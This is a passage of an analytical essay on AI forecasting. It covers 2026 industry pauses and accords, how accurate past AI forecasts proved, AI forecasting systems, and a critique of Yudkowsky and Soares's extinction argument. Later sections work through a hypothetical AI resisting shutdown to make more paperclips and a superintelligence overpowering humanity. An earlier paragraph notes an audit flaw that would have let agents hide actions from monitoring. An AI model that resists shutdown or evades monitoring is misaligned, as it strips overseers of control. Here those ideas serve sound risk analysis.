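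The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). But the government was also applying pressure, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into several AI companies. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which was to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

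### The November delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main stage of training its next model from November to at least January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the state of the art before using it to improve later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

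Six weeks is almost half of a company's three-month lead. The 14-day wait is a much smaller concession. If a new generation of models took four months, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Amodei recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and to investors who want new models quickly.

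Tech Trenches, a sceptical newsletter, notes that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. The company had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, filed on 26 October, so the decision was not new. The newsletter's author still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in such documents carries legal risks. The pause was partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, though they would make up for only part of the lost time.

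On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of a model's average loss. A loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7.0, and a loss of 1.81 gives about 6.1. Perplexity, like loss, does not measure whether a model behaves safely, so the thresholds would be only as useful as the safety tests used with them.

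The accord had also gained deadlines. On 3 December, US officials met the companies that had signed it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and said they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

### Who saw this coming

The summer's pauses surprised even people who followed the industry closely. On 19 August the technology commentator Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading companies seemed to be "sort of paused". He was used to a race, and he compared the situation to a caution flag, which tells racing drivers to slow down and stop overtaking. He noted that the companies had not formally agreed to slow down.

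*AI 2027*, the best-known detailed forecast, had considered something similar. This scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues released in April 2025, splits into two endings in October 2027. In one, the leading company slows down after finding evidence that its AI is misaligned, and in the other it races on. The forecasters therefore recognised that bad news might lead a company to slow down, but they placed the decision more than a year after OpenAI's first real pause. They predicted the technology more accurately. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

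By his account, Amodei called for a slowdown because of things he had learned in the preceding months. He could hardly have predicted this position in January, since he could not have known what he would learn by September. This is a small example of Popper's argument, because new knowledge changed what a powerful person wanted to do. A forecaster in January could still have said that serious incidents would make pauses more likely, and might have estimated the probability of such incidents. That conditional forecast would have been useful even without the details.

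Sceptics have a better record on what came after the pauses. In September the asset manager Invesco, in *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, expected the proposed slowdown to be "a short-lived story" for the investment boom and doubted that the companies were serious. OpenAI was training its best models again within weeks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all launched or announced products in the first days of October (International Business Times, *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*). OpenAI and Google released new models in November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares that month, so investors had not lost interest.

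The sceptics were wrong about some things. Anthropic had pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, and in June Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge the company would never have to keep. Five months later Anthropic announced a short delay that did not depend on its rivals.

### What incentives can predict

These events support the view that money and competition make some social behaviour predictable. A company that has spent billions on chips will want to use them, and one whose rivals are a few months behind will be reluctant to stop for long. Invesco's analysts thought they had a reasonable understanding of data centre investment and construction bottlenecks, because these projects are large and slow. They had much less insight into how much computing power AI companies and their customers would use. In early 2026, a forecaster looking at incentives could have predicted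 continued spending, frequent releases and a White House reluctant to regulate. It would have been harder to predict the timing of the pauses or Anthropic's decision to delay a model without being forced to by an accident.

Incentives can also allow more than one outcome. Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to slow down, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows invented values for how good each outcome would be for one of the companies.

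| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Both companies would most like to slow down together, but neither wants to slow down alone. If *q* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so a company does better by slowing down only if *q* is more than two thirds. With the same incentives, the companies will therefore both slow down or both race depending on whether they trust each other. If racing against a slower rival were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would do better by racing whatever it expected of the other, and it would be easy to predict that both would race.

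To predict whether the companies will slow down, an outsider therefore needs to know what each privately values and what it believes about the others. Even the companies lack some of this information. OpenAI said in November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Outside inspectors could make the companies' promises easier to believe. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, and OpenAI had already let METR and the research group Redwood Research examine its internal systems. The two groups found several weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified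 the fixes.

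## How accurate past forecasts have been

Researchers have checked many AI forecasts against what happened. Most were about test scores a year or two ahead, and far fewer were made decades ahead. Only a few forecasts about molecular manufacturing included dates that can be checked.

### Dates for human-level AI

In 1955 four scientists, including Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, proposed a summer workshop on AI at Dartmouth College. They thought that ten people could make "a significant advance" in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) considers this the most credible forecast of its time, because the organisers were leading experts and had divided the problem sensibly, but it was badly wrong. Ten years later the philosopher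 Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, so credentials were a poor guide to accuracy in this case.

Armstrong and Sotala also studied 95 predictions, published between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted dates varied widely and did not converge over time. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. If forecasters had known roughly when it would arrive, those writing in 2000 should have thought it much closer than those writing in 1970 did. The predictions are not a fair sample of opinion, since people with striking views are more likely to publish them, but they give little reason to trust experts' dates over anyone else's.

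Research on expert judgement helps to explain this. Experts tend to do well when similar problems recur and they soon learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day, but a prediction that AI will arrive in 20 years may take that long to check. Armstrong and colleagues add that people can estimate how long a project will take if it needs only hard work and money, but that it is much harder to predict when someone will have a new idea.

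### Test scores a year or two ahead

Forecasters get quicker feedback if they predict AI's scores on standard tests, known as benchmarks. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a contest with prize money to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June until 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecast was 12.7% and the best score was 50.3%. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from school to postgraduate level, the forecast was 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. Both scores were far above the range the forecasters had thought likely.

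The contest website limited how much uncertainty people could express, but this doesn't explain the whole error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50% even by then.

The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. The 50.3% result came out on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the forecasts would have looked slightly too high. One day's score is therefore a noisy measure of how well forecasters understand AI progress.

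Forecasts for the following year were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results fell well within Steinhardt's published ranges and that forecasters on the website Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Forecasts from his original contest site were again far off on the MMLU benchmark. One good year on two benchmarks is little evidence of lasting skill, though we would expect such an improvement if feedback helps forecasters.

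By 2025 the errors were smaller and less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for five benchmarks with the scores AI achieved. The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and for open-ended machine learning tasks. It was too low for computer security and simple computer use, and too high for fixing bugs in real software.

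Larger surprises came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts in 2022 about threats to humanity. Some were experts in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions about many subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

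Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. This method may work badly in a field where performance can rise from 7% to 50% in a day.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Other forecasters have expected too much of AI. In Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, most of the checked predictions about 2025 overestimated progress. In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which Taylor judges false in any sense that matters. Taylor notes that people who make bold predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI, so her collection leans towards optimists. She also says she has underestimated AI herself.

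These results therefore differ from the tournament's partly because different people made the forecasts, and partly because the questions were of different kinds. A benchmark score requires one good result on a fixed set of problems, while replacing programmers requires AI to do the work reliably and employers to change how they operate.

The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast, though the error was fairly small. Progress in 2025 was at 65 to 75% of the predicted pace. If progress continued at 75% of that pace, the events that the scenario placed in October 2027 would happen in August 2028. At 65%, they would happen in February 2029.

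The forecasters also moved some dates by more than this. In April 2025 their rough median date for an AI that could do all of a leading company's programming was 2028. Later that year Lifland's model, with every input set to his median, gave May 2031 for a similar milestone and July 2034 for superintelligence.

When forecasts for molecular manufacturing have been wrong, the dates have always been too early. In 1995 *Wired* magazine asked five specialists when someone would build the first molecular assembler, a machine that builds things by positioning molecules. Their answers ranged from 2000 to 2025, and Drexler's was 2015. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Treder and Phoenix founded, later considered molecular manufacturing almost certain by 2025. Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast of a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 was also wrong. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects molecule-sized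 robots to connect people's brains to the internet in the 2030s, so his forecast can't be checked yet.

Hardly anyone was trying to build the technology, so these failures do not show that it is impossible. But a forecaster who names a date is also predicting that someone will fund the research, and these forecasters were wrong about that.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened | Direction of the error |
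|---|---|---|---|
| 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | Steinhardt's contestants | 50.3% | Progress was faster |
| 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022 | Steinhardt's contestants | 67.5% | Progress was faster |
| 70.4% at recognising images altered to fool AI, by June 2022 | Steinhardt's contestants | A somewhat lower score | Progress was slower |
| 2.3% chance of the Olympiad result | Superforecasters in the tournament | AI reached gold standard in July 2025 | Progress was faster |
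| 62% on a computer security benchmark in 2025 | People surveyed for 2025 | 82% | Progress was faster |
| 88% at fixing software faults in 2025 | People surveyed for 2025 | 80.9% | Progress was slower |
| 40% on FrontierMath in 2025 | People surveyed for 2025 | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Pace of AI progress in 2025 | Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | 65 to 75% of the forecast pace | Progress was slower |
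| AI writing 90% of code by September 2025 | Amodei | It wrote less | Progress was slower |
| Hydrogen from renewable electricity at $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 | Superforecasters in the tournament | $7.50 | Progress was slower |
| A molecular assembler by 2015 | Drexler | Nobody has built one | Progress was slower |

Moving every predicted date earlier would have improved the tournament's AI forecasts but made Drexler's and Amodei's worse, so shifting all the dates in the same direction would not have corrected these forecasts.

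### From two years to thirty

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of April and May 2026. The panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. In under three weeks, the figure had covered 84% of the increase that the median expert expected over more than eight months.

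The same people also forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it happened, a central estimate of 2050. The experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' central estimate was 2047.

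A system can handle longer programming tasks and still be bad at much other work, so the error on the software question doesn't prove that 2050 is too late. But estimates of distant dates have been unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Rewording a question about the same level of AI can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Anyone using such a survey to plan for a particular decade should expect the next survey to give a different decade.

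Small errors in estimating growth rates also become large over time. If a forecaster thinks some ability doubles every 12 months when it actually doubles every 10, her forecast will be too low by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.3, after two years, which could be mistaken for bad luck. After 30 years, there will have been 36 doublings instead of 30, and her forecast will be too low by a factor of 64. The trend may also stop for reasons that have not yet affected the data. A good two-year record shows that she has described the recent trend well, but not that she knows how long it will last.

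In the tournament, individual forecasters did no better than they would have by assuming that nothing would change or by extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. These two simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow changes or unlikely events that did not happen. Good forecasters may therefore have little chance over a few years to show skill at predicting the breaks in trend that matter most over 30 years.

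There are few direct tests of long-range forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for five, ten and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage even at short range. The study is good evidence that some 25-year forecasts are informative. But the researchers deliberately chose things that rarely change, and AI has been changing quickly.

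Most older forecasts are difficult to use as evidence. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, found that many were too vague to judge and that few gave a probability. The information needed to check even a precise forecast may be hard to find. People tend to argue for or against long-range forecasting by citing a few famous successes or failures. A proper experiment would follow many precise forecasts for at least ten years.

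In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that fewer than half had arrived, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Those fields had long, steady trends in the cost and power of chips. This supports extending a trend that has a known cause, and gives reason to doubt predicted dates for machines that depend on several inventions nobody has made.

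### Forecasts of extinction

Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 tournament, reported that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups had months to debate and were paid to make good arguments, but neither group persuaded the other to change its forecast much.

If people survive to 2100, the result will hardly help to decide who was right. The chance of surviving AI was 97% by the experts' estimate and 99.62% by the superforecasters'. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be correct should then give the superforecasters' estimate a probability of

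0.9962 / (0.9962 + 0.97) ≈ 50.7%.

If someone thought extinction forecasts of 3% and 0.38% were equally likely to be right, 78 years of survival would raise their confidence in the lower one from 50% to less than 51%. An insurer can tell a 3% accident rate from a 0.38% one by counting crashes among thousands of drivers, but there is only one humanity to observe. The Brier score would not separate the forecasts much either, since both would score almost perfectly if humanity survived.

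The organisers had hoped that accuracy on the short-range questions would show whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions answered, a modest link is still possible, but neither side can yet claim that the better forecasters support it.

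The AI experts did better than the superforecasters on the four AI results described earlier, giving what happened between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability. These questions are closely related, because an AI that becomes much better at mathematics often becomes better at other tests too. If they were independent, the four ratios could be multiplied, and the evidence would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. At the other extreme, if all four results measure the same surprise, it favours them by a factor of only two to four.

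The experts' advantage was only in predicting how fast AI improves. Estimating the risk of extinction also requires predicting how a very capable system would behave and whether people could stop it. The experts' better results are a reason to take their concern more seriously, since fast progress leaves less time for safety work, but they do not show that 3% is closer to the truth than 0.38%.

The organisers also asked participants to predict how others would answer, and rewarded accurate predictions. This let them pay people for careful answers to questions that may never be settled. However, someone can win by predicting a mistake that everyone else makes, so the method tests how well people understand one another's opinions, not whether those opinions are true.

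### AI forecasters

Some of these weaknesses come from human limits that AI might overcome, such as how much a person can read. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested leading language models on 464 questions from Metaculus. The models' Brier scores appeared better than the human crowd's but were significantly worse than expert forecasters'.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, a year later, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate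 how they would have done on the newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions in the autumn.

In September, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest in forecasting current events, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that in July Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of an AI winning that contest at 15%. The contest has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on who wins. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, makes a similar point, comparing such contests to exhibition matches. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters'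 predictions, argues that people and AI should forecast together. That forecaster and Good Judgment both have a commercial interest in the outcome, but more than one source provides evidence that AI is now close to the best human forecasters.

AI's main advantage is that it can do a lot of research quickly. For one question, an AI system read Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. A forecast of whether rates of the common cold would halve by 2040 took five minutes and cost Alexander $8. At that price, a government could ask how thousands of possible policies would change a risk, which would be far too expensive with human superforecasters.

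Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (what will happen if something else does) than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. AI companies tend to pause after serious incidents, so disasters might be more common in futures with pauses than in those without, even though the pauses themselves reduce the danger. An official needs to know what a pause would cause, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Researchers are therefore testing AI forecasters on a computer strategy game, which lets the researchers return to a saved position, change one decision and play on.

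Like people, AI forecasters have found AI hard to predict. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. OpenAI claimed a solution in September. Some specialists see such misses as a single run of bad luck, because surprises in different areas of AI tend to happen together. If so, forecasters who now correct for these misses by assuming ever faster progress could overestimate it.

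Agreement between AI systems is weak evidence that they are right. Alexander asked two of them for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, enforced by checks on data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. The systems may use similar models and draw on the same news, which would lead them to make the same errors. Alexander did not accept the answers, partly because the systems have no track record on questions of this kind.

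Better forecasters could avoid errors that come from missing a relevant report, misusing statistics or neglecting past cases. They could also identify the experiment that would teach people most about how long a replicator takes to copy itself, or about the returns parameter for AI research, but somebody would still have to run it. They also could not read about a decision that a president has not yet faced.

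It is unclear how much forecasts can still improve. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained people, because they think most of the remaining error comes from chance. The results so far fit this prediction, since AI has matched the best human forecasters but not clearly surpassed them. Alexander expects the question to be settled by about 2028. In the past, greater skill has let people forecast further ahead without removing the limit on how far they can see. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

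AI may shorten the wait for evidence about long-range forecasting. Researchers could train a system only on text written before 1990, ask it to forecast the following 30 years and check its answers immediately. They would have to keep later information out of the training text. By repeating the test with different starting years, they could learn which kinds of questions stay predictable for decades. The test would reveal less about extinction, because humanity survived every period they could use.

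## The argument that disaster can be predicted even if the path cannot

Forecasters have often misjudged when AI would reach some level of ability, and neither side of the 2008 debate foresaw the method that developers now use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, accept that such timing and methods are hard to predict. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people can still predict the outcome. This is an endpoint prediction, a forecast of where a process ends but not how or when it gets there.

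### When the end is easier to predict than the path

Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes the passage in which they use this example and conclude that "we know where almost all paths lead".

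Ice melts in hot water because heat can spread evenly through the glass in far more ways than it can stay divided between the water and the ice. If the water is at 80°C, melting a single gram of ice multiplies the number of possible arrangements by about e^(2 × 10²²), a number with more than 8 × 10²¹ digits. Nothing steers the molecules towards the rare arrangements in which the ice survives, so it melts whatever path they take.

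A novice playing against the chess program Stockfish cannot predict its moves, because she would have to play as well as it does. She can still predict that she will lose, even though both players' moves affect the result. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, applies this to AI, arguing that the smarter a system is, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goal.

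Chess ratings put a number on the novice's chances. Against an opponent rated *d* points higher, a player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

With a gap of 2,000 points, she should score about one point in 100,000 games. The formula is less reliable for gaps this large, but nobody doubts who would win. The result still depends on the starting position. If Stockfish began without its queen and both rooks, a good club player would expect to beat it.

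Next month's weather is an endpoint that cannot be predicted. Suppose small errors in measuring today's atmosphere double every two days. After 15 doublings in 30 days, an error of a thousandth of a degree would grow to 33 degrees if nothing limited it. In practice, the forecast becomes no better than a guess based on the time of year. Almost identical starting conditions can lead to sunshine or a storm, and the paths do not converge with more time.

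Forecasters can therefore predict an endpoint without knowing the path only if nearly all the likely paths lead to it. They also have to know which endpoint that is, either from a well-tested theory or from many similar cases. They have both for ice cubes and chess. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a prediction about one has to rely on theory.

A prediction of disaster from AI depends not only on most possible AI systems being dangerous, but also on developers probably failing to find a safe one. The second condition matters because people can aim for unusual outcomes. Almost every way of joining the parts of an aeroplane produces something that cannot fly, but most aeroplanes fly because engineers choose one of the few arrangements that work.

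### Hard calls and easy calls

In their introduction, *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, Yudkowsky and Soares call a prediction an easy call if someone with the right background can make it confidently, and a hard call if nobody can. Predicting that a particular lottery ticket will lose is an easy call, while predicting the winning number is a hard one. They also think it is usually an easy call that if something is useful and physics permits it, people will eventually do it.

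*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, also on the book's website, treats the date of superintelligence as a hard call and compares it with the date of the first atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard helped warn the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have told it that one would be ready to test in six years.

Quirk searched the book for its easy calls and found about a dozen. People can already check some of them, such as the prediction that Stockfish will beat the reader at chess. Others include the claims that superintelligence could defeat humanity and would leave no survivors. Successful predictions about lotteries and chess cannot show that the claims about superintelligence are equally easy, because the evidence for those claims is of a different kind.

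One prediction on the list failed. In 1972 an airliner broke up about ten kilometres above Czechoslovakia, and anyone would have predicted that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares cite her as a reason for hope. One such exception is compatible with a forecast of 99.9%, but not with certainty. Quirk agrees that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, but objects that the comparison with physics implies a confidence close to that of a natural law.

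### From training to extinction

The book's central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) divides the case for this into four claims that must all be true: current methods can produce superintelligence, its goals will conflict with human survival, it can overpower people, and people cannot recover from the first failure. The claim about goals needs two arguments, one about training and one about what different goals have in common.

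**Current methods can produce superintelligence.** Human brains show that physics permits intelligence, and it would be a strange coincidence if they were the best that physics allows, so someone could probably build a superintelligence eventually. It is less certain that current methods will be enough. Barrett and colleagues accept that AI has become more capable as developers have used more computing power and data, but question whether this will continue. Whether current methods are enough also depends on how much progress further AI research yields, which nobody has measured well.

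**Training does not yield the intended goals.** A system's goal here means the outcome its behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not it feels desire. Developers adjust a neural network until it behaves well in training, but they do not write goals into it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this growing an AI instead of crafting it. Many goals could produce the same good behaviour. An AI trained to paint a barn red might aim to produce red barns, but it might instead aim for bright colours, smooth arm movements or its owner's approval. The owner would see the difference only when the AI could do something new.

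Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sugar and fat, which were sources of energy, and their descendants now eat ice cream. It also favoured sexual desire because sex produced children, but people later invented contraception.

A small experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues shows a similar effect in AI. They trained a program to collect a coin in a simple video game, always placing the coin at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the far right. It had learned to go right, which had always worked in training. Barrett and colleagues count such experiments as evidence for the claim about training, but note that people dispute how far the results apply to language models.

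In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that evolution is a poor comparison for AI training. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not reward them for caring about it. Language models learn about human values from the text they train on, so developers can reward behaviour that reflects those values. Developers can also test a model in many situations and change the training when something goes wrong, whereas evolution cannot plan ahead.

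This objection to the analogy is strong, but it does not establish what training will produce. A system can represent what people value without acting on it, just as a fraudster can understand honesty. Emergent misalignment is good evidence that goals can go wrong, but it occurs inconsistently and can often be avoided, so it is weak evidence that they nearly always will.

**Gaining resources and resisting shutdown help achieve most goals.** The comparison with Stockfish works because everyone knows Stockfish is trying to win. If training gives a superintelligence unpredictable goals, nobody can infer human extinction just from its ability to achieve them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need some consequence that very different goals share.

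The philosopher Bostrom (2012) had already made such an argument using two theses. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the book's website, compares such agents to drivers with different destinations, nearly all of whom need to stop for fuel.

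Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work, defines the idea more precisely. It divides all possible strategies into two groups, such as those in which an AI stays switched on and those in which it does not. If the best strategy for most goals that can be described simply is in the first group, staying on is a convergent strategy.

Suppose an AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It will make a million if it keeps running and 100,000 if its owners switch it off tomorrow. If it resists, it has a 50% chance of staying on, but if it fails, the owners switch it off at once and it makes none. Resisting yields an average of

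0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000 paperclips,

five times as many as accepting shutdown. The calculation would be the same for diamonds. But if the AI's goal were to make 100,000 paperclips by tomorrow and then stop, accepting shutdown would achieve it for certain, and resisting would halve the chance of success.

Convergence is therefore much stronger for open-ended goals than for limited ones. Most people have limited aims and do not try to conquer the world. A defender of the book can answer that if an AI has dozens of goals, only one needs to be open-ended for more resources to be useful. Bostrom's theses do not show whether training tends to produce open-ended goals, which is a question about algorithms.

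Even an AI that gathers resources might leave people alone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether it might keep people as workers, trading partners or pets, and argue that it could meet each of those needs better without them. People might also build a rival superintelligence, which would give the first AI a reason to remove them.

An AI might be able to spare humanity and still use almost all of the Sun's output, though, because only about one part in two billion reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky answers that a completely indifferent AI would not give up even that fraction. The outcome then depends on whether training leaves the AI with a little concern for people or none.

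**A much more capable system wins.** Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a superintelligence would defeat humanity. They expect it to use technology that people did not know was possible, and they compare humanity to the Aztecs facing Spanish guns. A superintelligence might have many ways to win and need only one to work, so an implausible step in any particular story does little to weaken the general claim that it would win.

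Superior technology only partly explains the Aztecs' defeat. Hernán Cortés also had thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. An AI might find human allies too. But the starting position matters, as it does in chess, and people would begin with control of the power stations, the chip factories and the army. It is unknown how much intelligence can make up for this, and the answer depends partly on quantities such as the speed of molecular manufacturing.

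Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers will not get a second chance, because they can test their methods only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work once it is strong enough. They compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers cannot repair after launch, and to a nuclear reactor, where a reaction can grow faster than its operators can respond. They also compare it to computer security, because an intelligent opponent would look for gaps in any safeguard.

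A weaker AI might reveal its goals by attempting something harmful and failing, which would give people time to stop. But they would need to recognise the warning and agree on a response. Companies paused training after the incidents of 2026, but only for weeks.

| Premise | Algorithms | Social choices | Unmeasured quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods can produce superintelligence | Whether the methods have a limit | Whether anyone keeps trying | Returns to AI research |
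| Training does not yield the intended goals | What goals each kind of training produces | How much companies test | How often training goes wrong |
| Most goals favour gaining resources and resisting shutdown | Whether the goals are open-ended | What tasks developers set | How much concern for people remains |
| A much more capable system prevails | What abilities the system has | What people let it control | How far intelligence can replace resources |
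| There is no second chance | Whether people can read its reasoning | Whether governments act on warnings | How fast AI improves |

Every premise depends on things nobody yet knows. This does not refute the argument, because a conclusion can hold for nearly all likely values of an unknown. In Freitas's calculation for replicators, a thousandfold error in the starting mass barely changed the result. To make extinction an easy call, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that their premises hold for nearly all likely training methods, policies and speeds of progress.

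### Whether the end depends on the path

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that they have shown this. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's views, he agreed that people will probably build superintelligence one day and that it could be dangerous. But he had seen no convincing argument that events would lead to a single predictable outcome regardless of how people develop the technology.

Barnett thought the chess analogy relied on several unstated assumptions. Chess has two players, and one can win only if the other loses. The future might contain many AI systems with different goals. Some might work with people, and some might not pursue long-term goals at all. "Winning" is also vague. An AI could become richer than everyone else without killing anyone, just as people can become rich without killing their neighbours.

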